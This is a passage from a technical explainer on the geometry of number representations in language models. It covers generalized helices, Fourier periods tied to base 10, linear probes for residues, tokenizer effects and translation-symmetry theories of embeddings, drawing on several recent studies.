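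Tingley's proof shows why. If distances depend only on the difference between the numbers, then sliding every point along the curve by the same amount preserves all distances. This means the slide can be extended to a rigid motion of the whole space that the curve spans. We can use linear algebra to split any such family of motions into rotations in separate planes and a shift in the remaining directions. Steady movement in two directions is the same as steady movement along one slanted line, so one line is enough.

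The same argument works for whole numbers, with one addition. A single step can reverse a direction, multiplying it by −1, which a continuous slide can't do. This reversal is the period-2 component, whose sine is always zero.

The distances also determine the shape. A lemma in *An Introduction to Harmonic Manifolds and the Lichnerowicz Conjecture* (2010) shows that two screw lines with the same distances are congruent, meaning that a rigid motion carries one onto the other. So if the distances between a model's number vectors are an exact function of the difference between the numbers, the vectors lie on a generalized helix. The theorem does not determine the periods, however. A helix with periods 7 and 12 would have just as much translation symmetry as one with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

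Inner products are a different matter. The inner product of the vectors for $a$ and $b$ is

$$h(a)\cdot h(b) = c^2ab + \sum_T r_T^2\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(a-b)}{T}\right).$$

The circles' contribution to the inner product depends only on the difference between $a$ and $b$, but the line contributes the product $ab$. In the example above, the inner product is 0.89 for 1 and 2 and 6.09 for 11 and 12. Cosine similarity, which divides by the lengths of the two vectors, still differs between the pairs, at 0.81 for the first and 0.97 for the second.

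Kar and Karnick (2013), in *On Translation Invariant Kernels and Screw Functions*, show that inner products that depend only on the difference between two numbers always produce distances that also depend only on that difference, but the converse is false. A vector's inner product with itself is its squared length, so if inner products depended only on the difference, every number's vector would have the same length. The vectors then could not keep moving along a line, as they do in a helix. Even a perfect helix will therefore appear to have imperfect translation symmetry in a table of inner products or cosine similarities.

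Distances also have a weakness, because they depend on the coordinates. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) classify the quantities researchers measure by which coordinate changes preserve them. Rigid motions preserve distances. Uniform rescaling changes distances but preserves angles. An affine map (any invertible matrix followed by a shift) can change both but keeps straight lines straight.

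Suppose a circle of period 4 is stretched into an ellipse, with 0, 1, 2 and 3 at (2, 0), (0, 1), (−2, 0) and (0, −1). The distance from 0 to 2 is 4 but the distance from 1 to 3 is only 2, so distance no longer depends only on the difference between the numbers. Yet a single matrix, which takes $(x, y)$ to $(-2y, x/2)$, still moves each number to the next and 3 back to 0. Unequal distances may therefore reflect a stretched space in which one matrix still produces every step.

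### Partial, approximate and broken symmetry

Real number vectors can fall short of the ideal helix in several ways, which call for different explanations.

A partial symmetry has moves that apply to only some of the points. In a model with tokens for 0 to 999, a shift by 400 applies only to the numbers from 0 to 599, and it can be applied twice only to those from 0 to 199. Where a shift does apply, it may be exact. For example, 650 and 700 can be exactly as far apart as 250 and 300. A finite range by itself introduces no error, and the full symmetry may still be recoverable. Tingley proves that if the distance between any two points of a curve on a finite interval depends only on the difference between their parameters, the curve extends to the whole line in exactly one way. The 100 points from 0 to 99 on a perfect generalized helix would likewise determine the rest of it.

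Shift symmetry can hold over a narrower range of numbers than the tokenizer's. GPT-J's vectors jump at 100, so shifts may preserve the relations among numbers below 100 but fail for any pair that straddles 100. Only a shift of zero preserves the relations across the whole range.

An approximate symmetry applies everywhere, but with a measurable error. For example, if successive numbers on the period-10 circle were between 34 and 38 degrees apart, with an average of 36, every step would be close to the 36 degrees that exact symmetry requires, but few would equal it. Storan and colleagues measured this kind of error by averaging over the group. They took a table of how often pairs of months occur together in Wikipedia text, compared with chance, and replaced each entry with the average for all pairs the same number of months apart. The averages accounted for 87% of the variation in the table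 ($R^2$ = 0.87), where exact symmetry would give 100%. The same procedure works for numbers. The distance between 12 and 19, for instance, would be replaced with the average distance over all pairs that differ by 7. After every distance is replaced in this way, $R^2$ is the share of the original variation that the averages account for.

Broken symmetry leaves a smaller group intact. Take the helix from the table above and suppose, for illustration, that every multiple of ten has an extra component of length 0.5 in a direction of its own. The distance from 4 to 5 is still 0.65, but the distances from 9 to 10 and from 19 to 20 are now 0.82. Shifting by one no longer preserves the pattern, so the symmetry has shrunk from all the integers to the multiples of ten, which still preserve the pattern exactly.

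Averaging over all shifts would give a poor score for both a broken symmetry and an approximate one, so that score alone can't distinguish them. Averaging only over shifts by ten can, because the error largely disappears if the symmetry is broken, but most of it remains if the symmetry is approximate, with errors scattered over all the numbers.

Storan and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales. Transposition, which moves every chord up or down by the same interval, explained 83.0% of the variation in how often chords occur together. A larger group, which also includes inversions that exchange major and minor chords, explained 82.2%. Adding the inversions lowered the explained variation by only 0.8 percentage points, so there is little sign that the inversion symmetry is broken. Most of the variation that the larger group leaves unexplained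 is also unexplained by transposition alone.

The smaller group can never do worse in such a comparison, because it imposes fewer constraints. The numbers from 0 to 99 have 4,950 pairwise distances. Full translation symmetry replaces these with 99 averages, one per difference, while symmetry under shifts by ten allows 945, and the extra freedom is bound to improve the fit somewhat. Storan and colleagues therefore also compared their candidate symmetries on chorales left out of the fit, where unnecessary freedom gives no advantage.

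### Fitting a one-step map

A more direct test is to look for the screw motion itself by using regression on the vectors $v_0, v_1, v_2, \ldots$ to find the matrix $A$ and constant vector $b$ for which $Av_n + b$ comes closest to $v_{n+1}$ on average. The constant $b$ accounts for the fixed advance along the line at each step. The remaining error, relative to the typical distance between consecutive vectors, measures how far "add one" is from being the same move everywhere. The map need not preserve distances, so a stretched circle can fit as well as a round one.

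In a space with thousands of dimensions, any 100 linearly independent vectors pass this test perfectly, even random ones with no structure. Some matrix takes the first vector exactly to the second, the second to the third, and so on, and the last back to the first. The test is therefore informative only if the experimenter reduces the vectors to a few dimensions, predicts steps left out of the fit, or preferably does both.

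A good $A$ is also weaker evidence of group structure than it may seem. Any invertible matrix generates an action of the integers, because $A^{m+n} = A^mA^n$ always holds and the inverse handles subtraction. With a constant vector, the same is true of the combined map. Because the group law can't fail here, it provides no evidence. The match with the data can fail, since applying the map $n$ times to $v_0$ may not give $v_n$.

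A cyclic action must also return every point to its start after T applications. A turn of 36 degrees does so after ten steps. A turn of 37 degrees overshoots by 10 degrees after ten steps and by 100 degrees after 100, even though each step is only 1 degree too large. On a perfect number helix, ten applications return each point on the period-10 circle to its start but move the whole vector ten steps along the line, so the cyclic test makes sense only for one circle at a time.

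*When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (Serval, 2026) applied these tests to the days of the week, which do wrap around. Serval fitted a map that moves the state of the language model SmolLM3-3B for one answer to its state for the following day, then applied the map seven times. An exact cycle would return to the starting point. The result missed it by roughly a third to a half of the length of a one-day move (0.12 to 0.23 in squared distance), so the symmetry is approximately cyclic. When Serval put the resulting vector back into the model, the model's prediction stayed the same in 83–90% of cases.

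Serval also warns of a loophole in fitting a separate map for each shift instead of using powers of one map. Suppose every fitted map were the correct one multiplied by −1. Any two applied in succession, including a shift and its inverse, would give the right result because the signs cancel. But each single shift would be wrong, and the map for "no change" would reverse every vector. Checks of how maps combine are therefore meaningful only if the maps also predict single shifts correctly.

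In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the one-step test on numbers in Gemma4-12B-it. They took the model's vectors from just before it writes the answer to an addition or subtraction, and reduced them to the 22 dimensions that best control that answer. They then fitted an "add one" map on additions given as text and tested it on held-out numbers. The result was nearest to the correct next number in 66.7% of cases. After they aligned the other tasks' vectors with these, the same map scored 65.0–70.0% on subtractions and on problems given as images. Leaving the vector unchanged, or applying a random map of the same type, scored close to zero.

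The map became less accurate with each repetition, and after the intervention the model wrote out the complete next number, as intended, in only 9.5% of cases. Juan and colleagues conclude that they found a local regularity and not the way the model does arithmetic. But part of the decline may come from their restriction to orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect about a fixed origin and preserve every vector's length. Such a map can turn circles, but it has no shift block and cannot advance steadily along a line, so repeating it would eventually fail even on a perfect helix.

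## Why do numbers, which never wrap around, get components with periods 2, 5 and 10?

Arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer 10. Taking remainders mod 10 preserves addition, but so does taking them mod 7 or mod any other whole number above 1. For example, 38 + 47 = 85 becomes 3 + 5 ≡ 1 (mod 7).

Ten matters because people write numbers in base 10. A number's last digit determines its residues mod 2, 5 and 10, its last two digits determine its residue mod 4, and its last three determine its residue mod 8, but its residues mod 3 and 7 depend on every digit. In base 12, the last digit would instead determine the residues mod 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12.

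A language model doesn't always receive a number as digits, though. Llama 3's tokenizer turns 710 and 720 into two unrelated tokens, and neither token shows that its number ends in zero, so Levy and Geva were surprised that their probes worked best in base 10. They presume that the training text often gives a model a use for a number's digits. They also suggest that storing digits protects against noise. If the model held 120 as a point on a line, a 1% error could turn it into 121, but the same error would be too small to change any single digit. Protection against noise would explain why a model stores digits in some base, but not why that base is ten.

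### Round numbers in the training text

Fu and colleagues looked for the periods in the text itself. They counted how often each token from 0 to 999 occurs in a 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The Fourier transform of these 1,000 counts has peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, much like the spectra of the embeddings.

These peaks exist because people favour round numbers. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, analysed more than 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus and found that round numbers occur more often than other numbers of similar size. Jansen and Pollmann (2001), in *On Round Numbers*, found the same in Dutch, English, French and German. One reason is that a speaker may use a round number in place of a nearby one, such as 100 for 103, but not the reverse. Woodin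 and colleagues note that which numbers are round depends on the base. For example, 15 and 30 may be round when people tell the time, because an hour has 60 minutes.

*The compositional nature of number concepts* (Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2025) measured how often number words from 1 to 99 appear in Google Books, in six languages. Frequency falls roughly with the square of the number, so a number twice as large is about a quarter as common. On top of this trend, in the paper's regression for English, divisibility by 10 raises log frequency by 1.13, divisibility by 5 by 0.40, by 3 by 0.13 and by 2 by 0.12. Divisibility by 7 has no significant effect. Rounding seems to explain much of the excess at multiples of ten. Numbers ending in 1 are less common than those ending in 2 and, in every language except Italian, than those ending in 3, as expected if writers often round 41 to 40.

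A preference for multiples of ten would by itself produce all three peaks. Suppose every multiple of ten were equally common and all other numbers equally rare. The Fourier transform of that list has equal power at every frequency that is a multiple of 1/10, so it has peaks at periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. A further preference for multiples of five adds to the peaks at 5 and 2.5, and one for even numbers adds to the peak at 2. With the coefficients from Pajot and colleagues, the power at periods 5 and 2.5 is about 2.9 times the power at 10 and 3⅓, and the power at period 2 is about 2.3 times that at 10 and 3⅓. The preference for multiples of three produces only about a seventh as much power at period 3 as at period 10.

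This also makes sense of the peak at period 2.5 that Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in the embeddings of GPT-2-XL, alongside peaks at 2, 5 and 10, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. No number has a residue mod 2.5, but any pattern that repeats every five numbers can contain a wave of period 2.5, which fits into it exactly twice.

Fu and colleagues tested whether frequencies are enough to produce peaks in a trained model by replacing every number in the training text with a random draw from the overall distribution of numbers. The number 100 was then as common as before, but it could appear anywhere a number had been. A transformer with about 300 million parameters trained on this text still developed the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10.

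These components likely arise through the model's output. These models use the same embedding table for input and output, so the score for a number token is the inner product of the model's final vector with that token's embedding. For a model to predict 100 more often than 101 in all contexts, their embeddings must differ along some common direction. Position along that direction would track how often each number appears, including the periodic pattern in those frequencies. That single coordinate could produce every peak in the spectrum without the embeddings forming a circle.

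### Why a peak may not reveal the residue

A Fourier peak does not guarantee that a probe can read the residue. Fu and colleagues base this claim on a theorem about power. For a period T that divides the number of embeddings N, they add up the power at all frequencies whose waves repeat every T numbers:

$$\Phi_T = \|F_{1/T}\|^2 + \|F_{2/T}\|^2 + \dots + \|F_{(T-1)/T}\|^2.$$

These frequencies are the harmonics of T. If we group the numbers by residue mod T and average the vectors in each group, the average squared distance of these T group averages from the overall average equals $\Phi_T/N$. In the small example from the first section, even numbers have the vector (3, 1) and odd numbers have (1, 1). The overall average is (2, 1), and each group average lies at distance 1 from it, which matches $\Phi_2/N = 10/10 = 1$.

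The first part of the theorem is that if $\Phi_T = 0$, no linear probe can predict the residue better than chance. With zero power, all the group averages coincide, so the best fit for a logistic regression, the kind of linear probe Fu and colleagues train, gives the embedding zero weight. Strictly, a hand-picked threshold could still beat chance. If three even numbers lay at −2, 1 and 1 and three odd numbers at 2, −1 and −1, both averages would be 0, but guessing "even" for everything above zero and "odd" for everything below would be right four times out of six.

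The second part is that a large $\Phi_T$ guarantees nothing. For any amount of power, there are embeddings that have at least that much and still keep every linear probe as close to chance as one likes. The proof builds them with a single coordinate. Write each number as $n = r + mT$, where $r$ is the residue and $m$ counts the complete blocks of T below $n$, and set

$$e(n) = Ar + Bm.$$

For T = 10, the number 47 has $r = 7$ and $m = 4$. With A = 5 and B = 0.03, it lies at 35.12. Of the numbers from 0 to 999, all those ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 start at 40, so nine cuts separate the ten last digits perfectly. Raising B to 50 puts the numbers in their natural order, and the last digits run from 0 to 9 a hundred times. A linear probe for ten classes can divide a line into at most ten intervals, so it then gets at most 10.9% of the last digits right. Yet $\Phi_{10}$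 is 206,250 in both cases, because the block term adds the same average amount to every group, whatever the value of B.

The construction is a weaker argument about peaks than it looks. With A = 5 and B = 50, $e(n)$ is $5n$, an evenly spaced number line. It has plenty of power at period 10 but no peak there, because the neighbouring frequencies have about as much. In general, the power at each harmonic is $(AT/B)^2$ times the value predicted by the trend of the neighbouring frequencies. The proof requires B to be larger than (T−1)A, which for T = 10 keeps this factor below 1.24. The theorem therefore shows that power is not enough, which is slightly different from showing that a peak is not enough.

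The claim about peaks is also true, for a simpler reason. A Fourier transform combines the values for all the numbers, while a probe has to classify each number separately. Suppose every even number has the value 0.1 and every odd number −0.1, and add independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each value. Over 1,000 numbers, the expected power at period 2 is 11 times the expected power at other frequencies, but the best threshold classifies only about 54% of the numbers correctly as even or odd.

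Fu and colleagues found this combination in a real network. They trained several kinds of model on the same text with Llama 3's tokenizer and scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which rescales accuracy so that chance is 0 and perfection is 100:

$$\kappa = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}.$$

The transformer reached a κ of 96 for residues mod 2 and 85 for residues mod 10, where 85 corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%. Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network (one that reads text in order and carries a summary forward), reached 95 and 78. An LSTM, a recurrent design from 1997, had more power at the harmonics of 10 than the transformer, but its probes stayed at chance for every modulus.

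The LSTM's embeddings differ from the transformer's in how the numbers scatter within each residue group. Fu and colleagues looked for the direction with the highest ratio of spread between groups to spread within them. That ratio was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer. The LSTM's within-group variance was also 8,569 times larger in the widest direction than in the narrowest. A power spectrum can't show this because it adds up all the coordinates and so loses the directions.

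Cutting the LSTM from twelve layers to four made no difference. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to the running vector instead of replacing it, raised κ to 85 for mod 2 and 39 for mod 10. Much of the failure therefore came from the missing connections, not from recurrence.

### Digit codes and circles

Even a peak and a perfect probe together don't prove that a model has arranged the digits in a circle. Suppose each last digit has an arbitrary vector, and every number gets the vector of its last digit. The list of vectors then repeats every ten numbers, so all its power lies at frequency 0 and the harmonics of period 10. Unless all ten vectors are the same, at least one of those harmonics will have a peak.

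A simple case is a one-hot code for the last digit, in which each digit has its own direction, at right angles to the other nine. A linear probe can read the digit perfectly, but the digits are all equally far apart, so 7 is as far from 8 as from 2. The code has equal Fourier power at periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2, whereas a plain circle of period 10 would have power only at period 10.

A suitable matrix can map any ten linearly independent vectors onto ten points of a circle, in any order. A one-hot code would therefore pass Levy and Geva's circular probe test, and would pass equally well if the digits were first shuffled around the circle. Training the same probe with the digits in a scrambled order would be a useful control. If accuracy fell, the vectors would have to contain the natural order already.

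The intervention reversed and enlarged the part of the vector in the circle's plane to add 5 to the digit. It has a similar limitation, because the same operation in a one-hot code makes the digit five places away the strongest, followed by the digits next to it.

The uneven heights of the peaks are better evidence that the digits have some order. A one-hot code would have as much power at period 3⅓ as at period 10, but the peaks reported for GPT-J and GPT-2-XL don't include period 3⅓. Some digits must therefore be closer together than others. For example, strong power at period 2 means that digits of the same parity have something in common.

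The probes for different moduli also show that one circle of period 10 isn't enough. On such a circle, 2 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 3 and 8. The lines joining these pairs cross at the centre, so a linear probe can't separate one pair from the other, although each pair shares a residue mod 5. A linear probe can't read parity from the circle either, because odd and even digits alternate around it. A model in which linear probes can read residues mod 2 and mod 5 must therefore have something besides that circle, and separate components with periods 2 and 5 would be enough. Fu and colleagues' transformer had a κ of 63.5 for mod 5, well below its 85.4 for mod 10, even though the last digit determines both residues.

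### What the text has to contain

Since frequencies alone produce peaks but not readable residues, the residues must come from the contexts in which numbers appear. To find out which contexts matter, Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on several altered versions of the text. In one set of runs, they blocked attention to limit how many number tokens could interact. In another, they cut the text into short windows. In a third, called Swap Numbers, they kept the words but replaced each document's numbers with numbers that appeared consecutively elsewhere in the corpus. This kept the number sequences realistic but broke their connection with the words.

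| Training text | κ for mod 10 |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers interact | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers interact | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.3 |
| No numbers interact | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.3 |
| Swap Numbers | 28.8 |
| Every number resampled | about 0 |

All these models had nearly the same Fourier peaks. A model can learn a good deal about a number's last digit from the surrounding words alone, since κ is 45.0 even when no two numbers can interact. The results of Pajot and colleagues suggest one way this could happen. Multiples of five follow "about" relatively more often than they follow "exactly", while numbers ending in 1 or 9 show the opposite pattern. This would help a model tell 40 from 41, but not 43 from 47.

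Other numbers in the context also contribute to the signal. Letting eight of them interact brings κ most of the way back to its original value, and Swap Numbers preserves some of the signal even though its numbers are unrelated to the words. The tendency of certain numbers to occur together can shape embeddings systematically. However, the contributions of words and numbers can't simply be added, because shorter windows remove both.

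Older word-embedding methods, trained on the same 10 billion tokens, extract less from these contexts. Word2vec, which learns a vector for each word by predicting nearby words, reached a κ of 29.3 for mod 10, and a method based on counts of co-occurring words reached 27.1.

The choice of optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, had a smaller effect. For the transformer, κ was 85.4 with Muon, a recent optimizer, and 72.1 with the more common AdamW. Gated DeltaNet also did better with Muon, but Mamba-2, another recent recurrent network, did slightly better with AdamW. The peaks looked the same in every case. In the transformer, peaks and readable residues both grew gradually during training.

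In these small models, probes for residues mod 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance, and κ for mod 4 was 34.9. This fits the idea that models learn mainly what can be determined from the last digit. Fu and colleagues ran the same probes on the embeddings of larger, published models and found that those models learn more than this.

| Model | mod 2 | mod 3 | mod 4 | mod 5 | mod 7 | mod 9 | mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
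| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 99.8 | −10.4 | 77.6 | 98.4 | −12.8 | −8.7 | 99.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100.0 | 34.3 | 95.7 | 99.7 | −7.1 | −2.9 | 99.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 82.0 | 100.0 | −10.2 | 10.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) | 100.0 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 | 99.9 |

Residues mod 3 become readable before residues mod 7. Number words show a similar pattern in their frequencies, with multiples of 3 slightly more common than one would otherwise expect and multiples of 7 not. People count in dozens and divide the day into 24 hours, which gives writers some reason to use multiples of 3, but it is unknown whether this is why residues mod 3 become readable first. Base 10 makes some residues much easier to learn than others, but the embeddings of DeepSeek-V3 show that it doesn't limit a model to the divisors of ten.

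### Learning periods from sums alone

These periods can also arise without text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition problems alone, so the data carried no human preference for round numbers. In one version, the two numbers had up to nine digits, which the tokenizer split into groups of three. Training with either optimizer produced sharp peaks, and probes recovered residues mod 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. In the other version, both numbers and their sum were at most 999, so each was a single token. The frequencies varied with the optimizer and the random starting weights, and the probes performed near chance for every modulus.

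Single-token sums up to 999 never wrap around, so they are just as correct mod 1111 as mod 1000. Longer sums do wrap around. In 400,700 + 100,600 = 501,300, the last tokens are 700 and 600, and the last token of the answer is 300. To get it, the model has to add mod 1000, or in the group Z/1000. The earlier tokens follow the same rule once the model has allowed for any carry. A tokenizer that cuts numbers into fixed-width blocks of digits therefore gives the model a cyclic problem, even though the integers themselves don't form a cycle.

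The single-token models also had trouble learning to add. With AdamW, one of them fitted its training examples early but failed on new sums until it had processed about 1.6 to 2 billion tokens, when its accuracy rose suddenly. Another, with different starting weights, never learned to solve new sums.

Zhou and colleagues had earlier obtained a similar result with sums of two numbers up to 260. GPT-2-XL, trained on these sums from random weights, developed no peaks and reached 94.44% accuracy, while the version pretrained on text reached 99.74%. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 53.95% from random weights, but 100% when the researchers gave it fixed number embeddings from a model trained on text. Training on text thus provided a useful structure that the network did not develop from the single-token sums alone.

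To isolate the tokenizer's role, Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit sums with two different tokenizers. The models developed peaks and readable residues when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but neither when it gave most numbers a single token. This supports the explanation, though the second tokenizer also needs up to a million number tokens, each of which appears far less often in training.

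Wrap-around at 1000 doesn't by itself explain why the periods are 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues argue that the model needs high $\Phi_{1000}$ to tell the possible output tokens apart, and that this implies some power at every period that divides 1000. But with 1,000 embeddings, every frequency is a harmonic of 1000, so any set of well-separated vectors has a high $\Phi_{1000}$, whether or not it has any power at period 10. A circle that turns seven times in 1,000 steps, with a period of about 143, would also represent addition mod 1000 exactly.

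Models may learn short periods because they are easier to use. Neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart on a circle of period 10, but only 0.36 degrees apart on a circle of period 1,000. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point about GPT-2-XL's answers. The crest of a wave of period 520 is hard to place exactly at 108, while a wave of period 2 only has to be higher at even numbers.

### Bases 10, 15 and 16

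If the numeral system sets the periods, a different base should produce different ones. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit sums in three bases. Probes perfectly recovered residues mod 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and mod 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. Nobody writes ordinary text in base 15, so this is strong evidence that neither the transformer design nor human habits are needed to single out particular periods. But in base 16, the model developed apparently random frequencies, and the probes did no better than guessing.

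Base 16 should have been an easy case, because the last digit gives a number's residues mod 2, 4, 8 and 16, and addition in the last place wraps around as it does in base 10.

Fu and colleagues believe the explanation is the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that if $p$ and $q$ have no common factor, a residue mod $pq$ contains the same information as the pair of residues mod $p$ and mod $q$. For example, 7 mod 10 corresponds to 1 mod 2 and 2 mod 5, and no other residue mod 10 gives that pair. A model can therefore split a ten-way problem into a two-way and a five-way problem and solve them independently. The same holds for 15, which is 3 times 5. But 16 has no such split, because 2 is its only prime factor. A number's residue mod 8 already determines its residue mod 2, so the second adds no information. On this account, a model trained in base 16 gains too little from the smaller cycles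 to learn them.

This explanation has problems. It gives a reason why periods 2, 4 and 8 might not appear in base 16, but not why period 16 is also missing, even though the model in base 15 learned period 15 along with 3 and 5. It also fits poorly with the nine-digit sums, where the wrap-around was at 1000. The Chinese remainder theorem splits Z/1000 into Z/8 and Z/125, and neither splits further. By the same logic, that model should have gained little from learning periods 2 and 5, but it learned both.

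Other experiments show that networks can learn the smaller cycles in base 16 when the task requires them. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained small transformers on a task from the Collatz problem, which replaces an odd number $n$ with $(3n+1)/2$ and an even number $n$ with $n/2$. Given an odd number, the network had to apply the rule until the result was even, then halve until it was odd again. From 7, the sequence is 11, 17, 26 and 13, so the answer is 13. The number of steps of each kind depends on the starting number's last binary digits, which give its residues modulo powers of 2.

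In base 16, accuracy reached 99.7%. In all 56 bases that Charton and Narayanan tried, the networks learned one class of residues after another, with nearly perfect accuracy on the classes they had learned and less than 1% on the rest. Even in base 11, where you can't tell from a number's last digit whether it is odd or even, the network learned to handle numbers with residues 1, 9 and 11 mod 16. It learned no other classes and reached only 37% accuracy overall. The base therefore affected how much the networks learned but not which classes they learned first.

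The base had a larger role in a study of greatest common divisors. *Learning the greatest common divisor* (Charton, 2023) found that small transformers first learn the divisors they can recognise from a number's last digits. In base 10, these were products of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25. In bases 2, 4 and 1024, they were powers of 2, although none of these bases has two different prime factors. The networks sometimes learned other divisors much later. In base 1000, one network stopped improving for about 100 rounds of training and then suddenly learned to recognise common divisors of 3.

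These two studies measured the networks' answers, not their embeddings, so they don't show that the networks had circles or even Fourier peaks. But they are evidence against the idea that a base with a single prime factor prevents a network from learning residues. The task may explain the difference. The Collatz problem can't be solved without residues modulo powers of 2, and common divisors are defined by residues. For addition, a network can use many different frequencies, or perhaps none, and still be correct.

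The base therefore does not set the periods by itself. It makes certain residues easy to see, and the tokenizer determines whether sums wrap around, but the task and the training text determine which of those residues are useful for a network to learn. Fu and colleagues tried only one base with a single prime factor, 16, so trying more bases would help to test their explanation. If it is right, sums in base 12 should produce readable residues mod 3 and mod 4, and sums in bases 9 and 25 should produce none. If bases 9 and 25 gave clean periods, the failure in base 16 would need another explanation.

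## How much of the shape follows from translation symmetry in text?

Experiments with altered text show which contexts a model needs, but they don't predict the shape of its number vectors. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive such shapes by assuming that text has translation symmetry, meaning that how often two words occur together depends only on how far apart they lie on some scale, such as the calendar. This symmetry explains the slowly varying parts of the number helix better than it explains the circle of period 10.

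### From word counts to waves

The theory applies to word2vec and similar models, which learn one vector per word from counts of nearby words. Let $P_i$ be the probability of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ close together. The normalized co-occurrence matrix compares the two:

$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

An entry lies between −2 and 2, and it is zero when two words occur together as often as chance predicts. If 20 and 30 occur together three times as often as chance predicts, their entry is (3 − 1)/2 = 1.

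An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Karkada and colleagues start from an earlier result that training word2vec approximately amounts to finding the eigenvectors of $M^\star$ with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector gives one principal component of the embeddings, and word $i$'s coordinate on that component is the eigenvector's $i$th entry times the square root of the eigenvalue. With enough dimensions and no negative eigenvalues, the inner product of any two words' vectors equals their entry in $M^\star$.

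Under translation symmetry, $M^\star_{ij} = C(d)$, where $d$ is the distance between words $i$ and $j$, and $C$ is called the kernel. The pair January and February then has the same entry as the pair November and December. So does the pair December and January, because the calendar wraps around.

The eigenvectors of such a matrix are waves. Take $T$ words on a scale that wraps around, and multiply $M^\star$ by the list of values $\cos(2\pi kn/T)$. Each entry of the result is a weighted sum of the wave's values at distances $d$ on either side of $n$, with the same weights $C(d)$ wherever $n$ lies. The values $d$ steps before and after $n$ add up to $2\cos(2\pi kd/T)\cos(2\pi kn/T)$, so the whole sum is the original wave times a constant,

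$$\lambda_k = \sum_{d=0}^{T-1} C(d)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi kd}{T}\right).$$

The sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue. Together, the two waves place the word vectors on a circle of radius $\sqrt{2\lambda_k/T}$, and the vectors go round it $k$ times as $n$ runs through the scale. This is the simplest case of Karkada and colleagues' Proposition 1. If a concept wraps around and its words are evenly spaced, translation symmetry makes its embeddings a combination of circles, and the kernel determines their radii.

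In Wikipedia text, the kernel for months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them. Its eigenvalues therefore shrink as frequency rises, so the largest circle is the one that goes round once a year. The next largest goes round twice a year and bends the loop of months into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word embeddings and inside the language model Gemma 2 2B.

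### Scales with two ends

Historical years don't wrap around, and the ends of the scale change the waves. Proposition 3 covers this case for an exponential kernel. Let position $x$ run from −1 to 1 along the scale, and let $C = e^{-|x-y|/\sigma}$ for words at $x$ and $y$. The width $\sigma$ sets how slowly co-occurrence declines with distance. When the words lie close enough together to treat the scale as continuous, the principal components are alternately sines and cosines,

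$$\sin(k_1x),\quad \cos(k_2x),\quad \sin(k_3x),\quad \cos(k_4x),\ \ldots$$

with each cosine shifted to average zero and every wave rescaled to the same average size. The amplitude of the $n$th component is then

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}}.$$

The two ends determine the wavenumbers $k_n$. The wavenumbers of the sines are the positive solutions of $\tan k = -\sigma k$. In general these waves don't complete a whole number of cycles between the ends, so the curve doesn't close. The first two components form an open arc, and each further component adds a faster and smaller ripple.

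On an open scale, meaning one with ends, the waves also don't come in the pairs that make circles. A wrapped scale has a sine and a cosine of equal size at every frequency below the highest, and a rotation can turn one into the other. An open scale has only one wave at each frequency. The complete set of waves still reproduces $C(d)$ exactly, so translation symmetry is exact within the range. Keeping only the first few components makes the symmetry approximate, whereas on a wrapped scale it stays exact when whole circles are dropped.

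Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with embeddings of the years from 1700 to 2020. When they plotted one principal component against another, the points followed the predicted curves, except for local kinks at the two world wars. They attribute the kinks to the many Wikipedia articles about those wars, which make some years unlike their neighbours and so break the symmetry slightly. The theory also predicted the components' relative sizes well, but generally not their absolute sizes. One reason is that about half the eigenvalues of the actual $M^\star$ are negative, while the simple version of the theory assumes that none are.

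Words on a scale can form the expected shape even without occurring together more often than chance. Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry of $M^\star$ to zero, as if months co-occurred only by chance, and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal, such as "ski", which occurs more with December than with August, and "beach", which does the reverse. Number words from "one" to "seventeen", which aren't seasonal, could not restore the circle. Units, prices and ages could play the same role for numbers that seasonal words play for months. This would fit the finding that a transformer still learns something about last digits when no two numbers can interact.

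### What the theory predicts for numbers

Karkada and colleagues mention number lines as an example of an open scale, but they tested the theory on months, dates, years and US states. The following is derived from their formulas, not measured.

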